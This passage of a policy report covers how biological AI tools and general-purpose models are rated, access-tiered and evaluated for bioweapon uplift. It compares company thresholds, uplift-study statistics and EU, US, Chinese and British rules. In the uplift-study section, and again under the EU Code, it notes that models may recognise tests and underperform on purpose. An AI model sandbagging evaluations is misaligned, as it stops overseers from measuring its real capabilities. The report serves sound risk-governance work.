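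Academic developers have little money for testing and little reason to look for dangers in their own work. The Johns Hopkins Center suggests paying outside testers from a reserved part of the developers' research grants. Governments with large research budgets could afford this more easily. The Center also warns that if a government tests the safety of AI models by asking them for harmful biological designs, other countries might mistake this for weapons work. Reviewing published papers is much less likely to arouse that suspicion. A shared index is therefore an easier starting point for countries that distrust each other, even though shared tests would give more consistent results.

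### Tiers for data and access

A rating is more useful if it determines who can use a tool. NTI has proposed a framework for managed access that combines risk levels for tools, tiers of access, and ways to verify that users are legitimate. Low-risk tools could stay open to everyone, while users of a high-risk tool would have to show who they are and why they need it. Some developers already restrict access. Google DeepMind, for example, lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, a protein design model.

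*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* sets risk tiers based on a tool's capability, its accessibility and the possible consequences of misuse. It describes these tiers as a "coordinating heuristic", not a validated scoring system. They could help governments discuss the same tools, but they are a weak basis for a legal duty. A developer who challenged a rating in court could fairly ask what evidence separates one tier from the next.

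Training data can have tiers too. The Johns Hopkins Center would keep most biological data open but prevent the public release of a "highly sensitive" subset, which legitimate researchers could still use. It also wants tools that detect whether a model learned from such data, so that governments do not have to rely on developers' word. In a related proposal in August 2026, RAND recommended protecting biological tools and datasets that also contribute to medical advances, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

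Restricting data could work better than restricting individual tools because developers in many countries draw on the same sources. Of the 1,009 models in Epoch AI's survey with information on training data, 159 used the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of molecular structures. If the operators of a few large databases agreed on which new data to restrict, the rule would affect developers everywhere without a treaty. Similarly, 253 of the survey's 1,196 models build on an existing model, so if the makers of a few popular base models leave out certain training data, many other models are affected. The developers of Evo 2, a genomic model, and of the open version of ESM3 excluded certain viral sequences. Such exclusions protect less once a model's weights are public, because others can train it further. Database operators also cannot recall sensitive data they have already published.

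### Duties, names and access for poorer countries

A Red rating has no legal force, since neither RAND nor the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is a regulator. Manlangit and colleagues looked for laws and policies that might apply to protein engineering models and found 14 in the United States and four in Britain. None creates an enforceable duty when a model produces a design. Controls begin later, for example when someone orders synthetic DNA. The team did not have lawyers confirm its reading of the laws. It covered only this one category of tool and two countries, though both countries are among the most active in evaluating AI for biological risk.

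Two papers offer governments rules that would fill the gap. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI regulation, discusses identifying the riskiest tools, requiring assessments of them and giving unrestricted access only to researchers with relevant expertise. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) proposes an "if-then" framework, in which policymakers decide in advance what to do if tools reach a given hazardous capability. Countries could share the same thresholds but choose their own responses. For example, one might restrict access to a Red tool, while another only withholds public funding from its next version.

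The index does not publish the names of its finalists, which Manlangit and colleagues think is a deliberate precaution. Attackers could use a public list of Red tools to choose what to download, and eight of the 13 Red tools are freely available. But without the names, outsiders cannot check the ratings, and researchers who want to build on them have to guess which tools they cover. Manlangit and colleagues assembled a substitute list from Epoch AI's data and found that it lacked ProteinMPNN, an influential protein design tool. As a compromise, Epoch AI publishes its database without the information on safeguards, which people with a legitimate interest can request.

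RAND's planned Observatory will have a public website with summaries, and detailed assessments for "trusted government audiences", so RAND will decide which governments to trust. If a university in a country outside that group develops a tool rated Red, that country's government might know less about the tool than foreign governments do. RAND could reduce this problem by telling the developer and the home government about the rating even when it shares nothing else with them, though it may hesitate if it suspects that government of wanting to use the tool to make a weapon.

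Researchers in poorer countries have reason to worry about restricted access, though there seems to be no published evidence on how it affects them. A laboratory that cannot train its own model can download an open one today, but under managed access it would first have to convince a reviewer, probably abroad, that it is legitimate. Reviewers may find it easier to approve a well-known university in Boston than a small institute in Dhaka, even if both pose the same risk. Developers who restrict their tools could publish approval rates and waiting times by applicants' country, which would show whether the checks exclude risky users or mainly unfamiliar ones. A regional body could also vouch for local laboratories, so that a developer in California or Shanghai would not have to judge institutions it has never heard of.

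## An attempt to derive one minimum threshold for biological risk

A Red rating changes what happens to a tool only if someone has already decided what Red requires. For general-purpose AI models, developers have made many of these decisions in published safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities at which they will add safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tried to turn the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind into one minimum threshold each for cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. It proposed thresholds for cyberattacks and AI research automation, but concluded that the evidence on biology was too thin and set out what a usable threshold would need.

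### Similar words, different thresholds

The table paraphrases Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. It relies on Anterola and colleagues' quotations for the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks.

| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Replaces the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon |
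| OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or does the whole engineering work without people |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0, September 2025) | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | None |

The three lower thresholds look alike because they all concern attackers with little expertise or money, but none is quantified. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's policy, points out that the policy's lower threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them.

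The companies also measure help from different starting points. OpenAI's lower threshold is defined relative to the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's upper threshold is defined relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Suppose 2% of novices could complete some task with the tools of 2021, 4% with the AI models of 2023 and 6% with a new model. The new model would triple their success rate relative to the first baseline but raise it by half relative to the second. Two companies that both set the limit at doubling the success rate could therefore disagree about whether this model exceeds it.

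Anthropic's upper threshold has changed since Anterola and colleagues analysed it. The April 2026 version they used referred to significantly helping threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic admitted that "many models already" gave such help if the words were read literally, but it did not read them that way. On 26 May it revised the wording to match the threat it had in mind (Anthropic, 2026). The new, much more specific text describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that, without the model, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A literal reader could have put Opus 4.7 above the old threshold and below the new one.

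OpenAI's thresholds may change next. In August 2026 the company announced that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from December 2023 (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). But its stated reasons concerned cybersecurity, and in November OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still sorted biological evaluations under the existing High and Critical levels.

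The companies' classifications of their models are also hard to compare. Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as past its lower threshold in May 2025. Two months later, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced the same precaution for that product. OpenAI later treated GPT-5 as High while saying that it had no definitive evidence. Both versions of GPT-6.2 are also High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. The wording of the thresholds is not enough to determine whether Gemini was less capable in biology or Google wanted stronger evidence before it acted.

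The Chinese *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* uses two lines for each risk it covers, including biological and chemical risk. The yellow line is an early warning, and a model that passes it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model passes the red line, its developer should suspend development or release. In 2025 the Chinese evaluators found no model past a red line, but could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. The yellow line serves roughly the same purpose as OpenAI's High threshold. The upper levels differ more, since Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model passes the upper threshold make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more dangerous. A developer with a good enough argument could therefore continue rather than suspend development or release.

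### A minimum that everyone measures the same way

Anterola and colleagues propose the weaker form of harmonization, a common minimum, or floor, and a shared measurement procedure so that outsiders could check whether a model had reached that minimum. The argument for a floor is mostly about competition. A company that adds safeguards early bears the delay and expense while a rival with a vaguer threshold releases a similar model. Anthropic says this is why it cannot commit unilaterally to its own recommendations for the industry.

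The paper illustrates the idea with a cybersecurity case. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity and added safeguards. The model had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten, but this triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which has no cybersecurity threshold. Anterola and colleagues propose that any complete run within a fixed computing budget should trigger extra safeguards. Both models would have met that minimum threshold, and anyone with access to the simulation could have confirmed it.

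To find a comparable floor for biology, the paper starts from expected harm. For each way of carrying out an attack,

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the average harm if it does. The harm from AI is the difference between this product with AI and without it, added up over all the ways. AI could raise any of the three terms, for example by tempting more people to try.

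Suppose there are five attempts a year, each success causes 1,000 units of harm, and AI raises the probability of success from 0.001 to 0.0018. Expected annual harm rises from 5 units to 9, so AI adds 4. The paper then adjusts for how a developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, access for vetted users as less than 1, and a model with public weights possibly as more than 1, because users can copy it and remove its safeguards. If vetting halved the exposure, AI would add 2 units instead of 4.

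In these terms, OpenAI's lower threshold is mainly about P, what a novice could achieve, while Google DeepMind's is about the whole product. A model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's if few people would try or if each success would do little damage. This could happen even when the two companies' evaluations give the same results.

The paper breaks P down further, into a chain of stages:

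P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the probability that an attacker of a given skill gets through one stage after getting through all the earlier ones. The paper's stages run from planning to evading detection. Lack of information is the main obstacle to planning, while later stages depend more on materials, practical skill and institutional controls. A team skilled enough for one laboratory stage will often manage the next, and conditioning on earlier success accounts for this.

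At some stages, attackers may have several routes and need only one to work. If two independent routes succeed 20% and 30% of the time, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%. An assessor who considered only the better route would use 30% and underestimate the danger. Anterola and colleagues suspect that two of their six stages work like this, but they leave the question to experts.

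### What the uplift studies measured

The formula requires an estimate of how much AI changes each probability, which uplift studies might supply. The oldest such study that the paper discusses is a RAND red-team exercise published in 2024. Participants drew up attack plans, some with the language models of the time and some with only the internet, and there was no statistically significant difference in the plans' viability. The result was useful evidence about those models, but it is weak evidence about the models of 2026. It also does not give a probability for any stage, because RAND graded whole plans.

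Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to what the paper calls for. They compare protocols that participants write with and without a model. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The ratio was 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a signal. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor and found that it made more critical errors.

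It is tempting to read these numbers as a steady approach to the line and then a step back. But Anterola and colleagues call them small-sample estimates and note that they came without confidence intervals. An invented trial shows how much this matters. If each group had ten people, and scores within a group typically varied by 40% of the average, the 95% confidence interval around 1.97 would be roughly

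exp(ln 1.97 ± 1.96 × √(0.4²/10 + 0.4²/10)),

or 1.4 to 2.8. The interval around 1.82 would run from about 1.3 to 2.6. To show that a ratio of 1.97 was really below 2, Anthropic would need more than 5,000 people in each group. The drop for Opus 4.6 has another possible explanation, which is that newer models sometimes recognise a test and may do less well on purpose.

The ratio compares scores, and a protocol that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as likely to work, since one fatal mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent plan. The ratio is also limited because scores cannot exceed 100. If people without AI averaged 55, no model could double their score, so a trial with better-qualified participants might never reach the signal, however capable the model became.

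The two randomized studies from February 2026 again measured different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues divided their 57 novices by background. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, while 47 with scientific training and programming experience did the long computer tasks, typically one each. Any conclusion about novices in general from the written tasks therefore rests on ten people, however many questions they answered.

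Hong and colleagues gave all 153 participants four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to groups, so differences in prompting skill were less likely to affect the comparison. Participants worked without human guidance, and the models ran without their usual safety classifiers. The trial therefore tested the help the models could give rather than the help an ordinary customer would have received.

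| Study | What the ratio compares | Ratio with AI to without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Scores for written protocols | 1.82 | None given |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | Scores for written protocols | 1.97 | None given |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on computer-based biology tasks | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues | People who completed the core laboratory tasks | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

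If a law required safeguards at "an uplift of 2", the computer study would show clearly whether the threshold was met, Anthropic's trials would fall just short of it, and the laboratory trial would be inconclusive because its interval includes both a large drop and more than a doubling. Regulators would first have to specify which outcome they meant. The laboratory trial comes closest to testing a real obstacle, but its estimate is the least precise.

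Companies' reports from 2026 mostly describe uplift in words rather than numbers. OpenAI called the uplift from GPT-5.5 "modest". Anthropic reported that with Mythos Preview no plan was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. For GPT-6.2, Turner describes an exploratory test by Sequitur Research of how much laboratory work the model could do by itself, in simulation and with harmless organisms. This is one of the few evaluations of practical stages, though a simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong in a real laboratory.

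### Why biology still has no floor

For cybersecurity, the simulated attack covers the whole chain, still distinguishes between models, and has been run by an outside institute. Anterola and colleagues looked for a biological evaluation with the same advantages and found none. Long written questions about biological threats no longer distinguish between leading models. The Virology Capabilities Test still does, but it covers only part of one stage. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the model scored about 61% on this test, compared with 21.6% for experts, but finds no distinct step change in its biological capabilities. Models would have crossed a threshold set at expert level on this test long ago. Anthropic's trials are more relevant, but nobody outside the company can repeat them.

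Direct observation cannot supply the missing values either, because sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that no one knows N, has seen a full set of stage probabilities or can measure h. Cybersecurity experts, by contrast, can check their estimates against decades of recorded break-ins. An estimate of biological risk that is ten times too high could go uncorrected for years.

The remaining source is expert judgement. Researchers would ask specialists in biosecurity, biological weapons and biodefence for a range for each stage, with and without AI, and let them revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. A Monte Carlo simulation would then draw a value from each range, multiply the values and repeat this thousands of times, giving a spread of possible ratios instead of one number. Parts of this approach already exist. RAND's exercise had a proper comparison group, and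 other researchers have made stage-by-stage estimates for cyberattacks. But according to Anterola and colleagues, no published exercise for biology covers the full chain, gives a figure for each stage, states its baseline and has support across companies. A consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, is working on the problem in connection with the EU's AI Act.

In the meantime, the paper describes a preferred floor, under which developers would add safeguards when the simulated ratio exceeded a figure fixed in advance, such as 2, at the 90th percentile, and when the increase came mainly from the stages that currently hold attackers back. Taken literally, the first condition is met once a tenth of the simulations exceed 2. This is cautious, and it makes the result depend on the experts' uncertainty as well as their best guess. If the middle estimate were 1.5 and the experts largely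 agreed, the 90th percentile might be 1.7, and the developer would not have to act. If they disagreed widely, it might be 2.2, and the developer would have to act if the second condition were also met. Two countries whose panels gave the same middle estimate with different levels of uncertainty could therefore reach opposite results, which is a good reason to have one panel.

The second condition is harder to defend as written. Anterola and colleagues want to ignore gains at the informational stages, which they say can leave the probability of success unchanged. That doesn't follow from their formula, which multiplies the probabilities of the stages, so raising any one of them by 80% raises the result by 80%, however small the others are. The result does stay small in absolute terms, and an easy stage has little room to improve. Improving a stage that starts at 0.9 can raise the result by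 at most 11%, while improving one that starts at 0.1 could in principle multiply it by ten. So there is a case for watching the difficult stages most closely, but it depends on how small the starting probability is and not only on the ratio of improvement.

Those difficult stages may also be getting easier. Anterola and colleagues point to AI agents that guide laboratory work, robots that carry it out, and biological AI models that take over parts of design. A minimum threshold based on today's practical obstacles would need new estimates every year or so.

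### The same uplift in two countries

Because uplift studies are expensive and local conditions differ, countries might measure uplift together while each estimates its own baseline, meaning how likely an attempt is to succeed there without AI. An invented example with four abstract stages illustrates how this division of work could help.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Probability of success |
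|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A without AI | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0010 |
| Country A with AI | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0018 |
| Country B without AI | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0040 |
| Country B with AI | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0072 |

The countries differ only at the second stage, which A controls much better. AI multiplies the probability of success by 1.8 in both, so one joint study would be enough to measure this factor. But AI raises the probability by 0.0008 in A and by 0.0032 in B. With the same number of attempts and the same harm from each success, the model causes four times as much additional expected harm in B as in A.

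A common threshold for the ratio would not account for this difference. Suppose that both countries are willing to accept an increase of up to 0.002. Country A could then tolerate a ratio of 3 and country B only 1.5. With a common threshold of 2, neither country would take action on this model, although the increase in B is well above what it accepts. AI that helped only with the first stage could never exceed this threshold, because a probability of 0.5 cannot more than double, yet perfect advice at that stage would add 0.004 in B, twice the increase it accepts.

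So the division of work is sound here if the joint study measures only uplift and leaves the threshold to a later step. Each country would multiply the shared ratio by its own baseline, compare the increase with its own limit and decide.

The example assumes that uplift is the same everywhere, and it may not be. People who already have good teachers and libraries may gain less from an AI system than people who have neither. Language and equipment could also make a difference. Suppose that AI also helps with the second stage, raising it from 0.2 to 0.4 in A but only from 0.8 to 0.9 in B. The ratio is now 3.6 in A and about 2.0 in B. If A had used B's ratio, it would have expected an increase of about 0.001, but the actual increase would be 0.0026.

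Countries could respond by sharing results for each stage as well as the final ratio. They could then reuse findings for stages where conditions are similar, perhaps including planning if they share a language, and repeat the study only where they have reason to expect a difference. In the second version of the example, A could keep the shared result for stage 1 and test only stage 2.

Even local trials might not detect differences between countries. If two countries each ran a trial as imprecise as that of Hong and colleagues, the two ratios would differ significantly only if one was more than five times the other, so a difference as large as that between 3.6 and 2.0 would go undetected. Local trials would need to be far larger or measure intermediate steps that more people complete. Until such trials exist, a country that adapts the shared figure should state that it is relying on expert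 judgement about its own conditions.

A second objection is that epidemics cross borders, so a baseline is not purely a national matter. Suppose that each country has five attempts a year, each success causes 1,000 units of harm, and half of that harm falls on the other country. In the original example, AI adds 4 units of expected harm from attempts in A and 16 from attempts in B. Each country suffers 10 of these 20 units. Eight of A's 10 units come from attempts in B, so A's excellent domestic controls protect it from very little of the danger.

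Attackers can also cross borders. Someone in A could complete the second stage in B, where the probability is 0.8, and do everything else at home. A's figure of 0.2 is irrelevant for such an attacker, and the proper baseline for both countries is B's.

This weakens the case for letting each country decide alone what rules should follow from its baseline. Countries could still set the baselines themselves, since B's agencies probably know best how easy the second stage is there. One solution would be a common minimum based on the highest baseline among the countries where people can use the model, with any country free to set stricter rules. Companies would then have to add safeguards for users in A because of weak controls in B, and biologists in A would lose some useful help because of a problem they did not create.

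Fixing the weakness might be cheaper. If B lowered its second-stage probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the overall probability of success with AI would be 0.0018, less than half of what it was before AI arrived. In this example, A would gain more by helping B improve its controls than by persuading the developer to remove the AI system from both countries. The result depends on the invented numbers, and a better control at one stage helps less if attackers can find a way around it.

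B would have to reveal its baseline, and publishing its stage probabilities would show attackers where its controls are weakest. It could instead give other governments only the overall figure, 0.004. They could then calculate the added harm from a shared ratio, but they could not check the estimate or see that the second stage was the one that needed help.

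## The same evaluation under European, American and Chinese law

Companies still set most biological thresholds themselves, but laws increasingly determine how they must justify them and who may check their work. To see how much these laws differ, imagine an American company with several billion dollars in annual revenue. It has trained a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and wants to offer it in the European Union, the United States and China. (In reality, the leading American companies do not offer their models in mainland China.) Its evaluation file has five parts:

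- A benchmark. With safeguards off, the model answers 62% of questions about failed experiments correctly, against 40% for specialists.
- An uplift study. Of 60 novices with the model, 24 complete a harmless laboratory task (40%), as do 15 of 60 with only the internet (25%), a ratio of 1.6.
- A safeguard evaluation. Testers writing in English get harmful help in 4 of 500 attempts.
- A restricted annex with hazardous questions and the model's answers.
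- The company's conclusion that the model is below its own threshold, a ratio of 2.

The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.94 to 2.7 for the ratio. The model could therefore be past the threshold or give novices no help.

### The European Union

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art protocols. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the imagined model is covered.

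The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of its Code of Practice, requires signatories always to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, which include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". The study of novices is directly relevant to whether a model lowers those barriers. The Code is voluntary, but under the second paragraph of the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, a company that follows neither the Code nor a European harmonised standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

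The Code requires evaluations to have three qualities, and the file meets them unevenly.

- Internal validity means that a result is as accurate as possible within the test itself. Companies can show it with large enough samples, repeated runs and checks that the model did not train on the questions. The benchmark could do well here. The uplift study is weaker, because 120 people are too few to distinguish no effect from a large one.
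- External validity means that a result is a reasonable guide to what happens outside the test. The company would have to document how its novices and laboratory differ from likely attackers and their circumstances.
- Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. An outside tester could rerun the benchmark in days, but repeating the uplift study would require another 120 people. The Code also accepts other evidence, such as giving the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, secure access to the data and methods.

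None of the three has a numerical threshold, such as a minimum sample size. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) proposes practices for each, with separate suggestions for benchmarks and uplift studies, but these are not binding. Two companies could both claim validity for studies of very different quality, and the AI Office would have to decide whether each study was good enough.

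The Code is more specific about how testers should work. They must put at least as much effort into elicitation as the relevant attackers could, and guard against models deliberately underperforming. They need access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) used the elicitation rule to compare eight developers' reports, including those of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. A European requirement can therefore be used as a checklist for Chinese and American companies without any agreement between governments.

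Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or an early search finds nobody suitable. If the search finds nobody, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The company chooses its own risk tiers, but they must be measurable and at least one must lie above the model's current level. The company must also add a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. An estimate of 1.6 would therefore not be enough just because it is below 2. Because the interval reaches 2.7, the company would need a larger study, stronger safeguards or a good argument from other evidence.

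The company sends the results to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must contain all relevant results, a description of how the company ran and scored the tests, and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The company may redact only what national security laws require it to. The public gets at most a summary without sensitive details.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as it provides an interim report that justifies the release. The AI Office may therefore read about the uplift study after Europeans have started using the model.

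If the company finds the risk unacceptable, the Code requires it to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, improve its safeguards and assess it again. If the AI Office disagrees with a finding that the risk is acceptable, it usually starts with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Stronger powers have applied since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). In extreme cases, the Commission can also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to a Commission spokesman quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

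### Europe's own tests

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself, rather than rely on the company's file, to investigate a systemic risk or if the information it has gathered is insufficient. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what the Office may demand, including the model's weights and the same access as the company's employees. The Office can also order the company to switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the test. In urgent cases, the Commission may keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement.

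The AI Office has modest capacity to use these powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit has 36 people. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the Office's safety unit, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Enforcement has started with requests for information sent on 24 August 2026, which included additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

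The AI Office hires outside experts for biology. Its €9.08 million tender had six lots, including one for CBRN risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The FAR.AI consortium, which includes SecureBio, won the CBRN lot. FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, describes three years of work on risk models, scenarios, thresholds and evaluation tools. The results could give the AI Office its own threshold to compare with the company's ratio of 2.

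The tender also called for new tools that are "private to the Commission," according to the European Commission's *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. Secrecy guards against contamination, but if the private test gave a worse result than the company's benchmark, neither the company nor an American or Chinese institute could easily find out why.

Independence could be another difficulty. Before the Commission appoints experts to evaluate a model, it must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so the Commission would have to consider that work before appointing SecureBio. The rule covers experts who carry out evaluations but does not mention firms that only build the tests, although a test's design can affect the result as much as who runs it.

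### The United States

No US federal statute requires the company to test its model for biological risk. CAISI, the federal testing centre, can evaluate a model only if its developer agrees. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. A company that takes part might therefore give the US government access to its model weeks before the EU has a right to the full report.

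The order expressly states that it creates no licensing requirement, but the government can stop a release in other ways. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The imagined company would not know whether a ratio of 1.6 would probably lead to praise, a request for more tests or an order to stop.

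State laws are public and more predictable, but they regulate the company's procedure more than its result. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and imposes additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The framework must explain how they set thresholds and use outside evaluators, but the law does not prescribe a test or a standard of validity. If the framework promised an uplift study and the company ran one, the evaluation would probably be adequate. A company that breaks its own framework, or misleads the public about catastrophic risk, can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

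California defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For biology, the incident must involve "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon. The definition excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from other sources.

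The parts of the file therefore carry different weight than in Europe. The benchmark is relevant because it compares the model with specialists, although a good score on troubleshooting is only indirect evidence of help with a weapon. The internet-only group in the uplift study helps show what the model adds to public information. A model that made a crude attack slightly easier for many novices could matter under the European definition, which mentions barriers to entry, but fall outside California's if it gave no expert-level help.

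Before an attack, nobody can tell from a ratio of 1.6 whether it would injure 40 people or 4,000. To judge that, a company would need the kind of estimate that Anterola and colleagues found missing for biology.

New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027. New York's legislature originally passed a bill that defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. An attack that killed or seriously injured 70 people would have met California's threshold but not the original New York one, even though both states were regulating the same companies. Amendments then brought the New York act closer to California's. Large developers in New York will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California generally allows 15 days.

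Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How useful these audits are for biology will depend on what auditors examine. If they only compare the company's conduct with its framework, they could approve the 120-person study as long as the company had promised one. To decide whether the study justified the release, they would need biological and statistical expertise and access to the annex.

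### China

China regulates AI services and biology under separate rules. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The measures do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public, however capable the model is.

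China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 sets out how to test generative AI services. Providers build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and draw at least 1,000 at random, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of those drawn. Providers also test whether the model refuses enough of the questions it should refuse and answers enough of those it should answer. Most of the 31 risks concern areas such as political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights. The tests evaluate safeguards, and the standard sets no threshold for biological capability.

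The overall pass rate in China's standard can conceal a serious weakness. If 30 of the 1,000 sampled questions concerned biological weapons and the model gave harmful answers to all of them, it could still pass with 97%. To find the weakness, the provider would have to assess those 30 separately, much as the American company tested for biological misuse alone. But because China's standard fixes sample sizes and pass marks, two officials are more likely to reach the same verdict under it than under Europe's general requirement of validity.

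Version 2.0 of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2025, lists loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons among the risks of AI. The first version, from 2024, advised developers to exclude sensitive data about such weapons from training. The framework is voluntary guidance and does not specify what score or uplift ratio would be too high. The yellow and red lines that Chinese evaluators have proposed for biological and chemical risk are also voluntary.

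China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, is binding but does not mention AI. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons and sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may carry out high-risk and medium-risk research there, and they must get approval for it or register it. They must also assess the risks and prepare for accidents.

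The law could therefore apply to the company's uplift study but not to its model. If the company repeated the study in Shanghai and the laboratory task counted as medium-risk, a Chinese organisation would have to run it. These rules would not normally apply to a study done entirely at a computer, even if it revealed a more dangerous ability.

Cyberspace regulators would see the security assessment, while the public would see little more than the service's name on a list of approved filings. Regulators can order changes or suspend a service that breaks the rules. The imagined company's immediate concern would be whether the model's Chinese answers passed the standard. These texts would not require the company to submit the uplift study.

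### Britain's voluntary approach

Britain has no law that requires the company to evaluate the model for biological risk or show it to the government. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement, and much of its influence comes from its expertise. The experts behind the EU Code's safety chapter cited the institute's fast recruitment and higher pay as an example for Brussels, but noted that it has no regulation to enforce.

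Like the AI Office, the institute buys biological expertise from outside suppliers. In a procurement notice, AISI sought help with writing questions and grading rules, providing expert human baselines and supporting its uplift studies. The institute could use the company's methods to plan a better test, and the company might welcome an early warning about a weak safeguard. But if the institute concluded that the true uplift was above 2, it could not itself order the company to delay the release.

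### What each country could reuse

| | European Union | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test | Providers of models with systemic risk | No one under federal statute; in California, large developers must follow their own frameworks | Providers of certain public AI services | No one |
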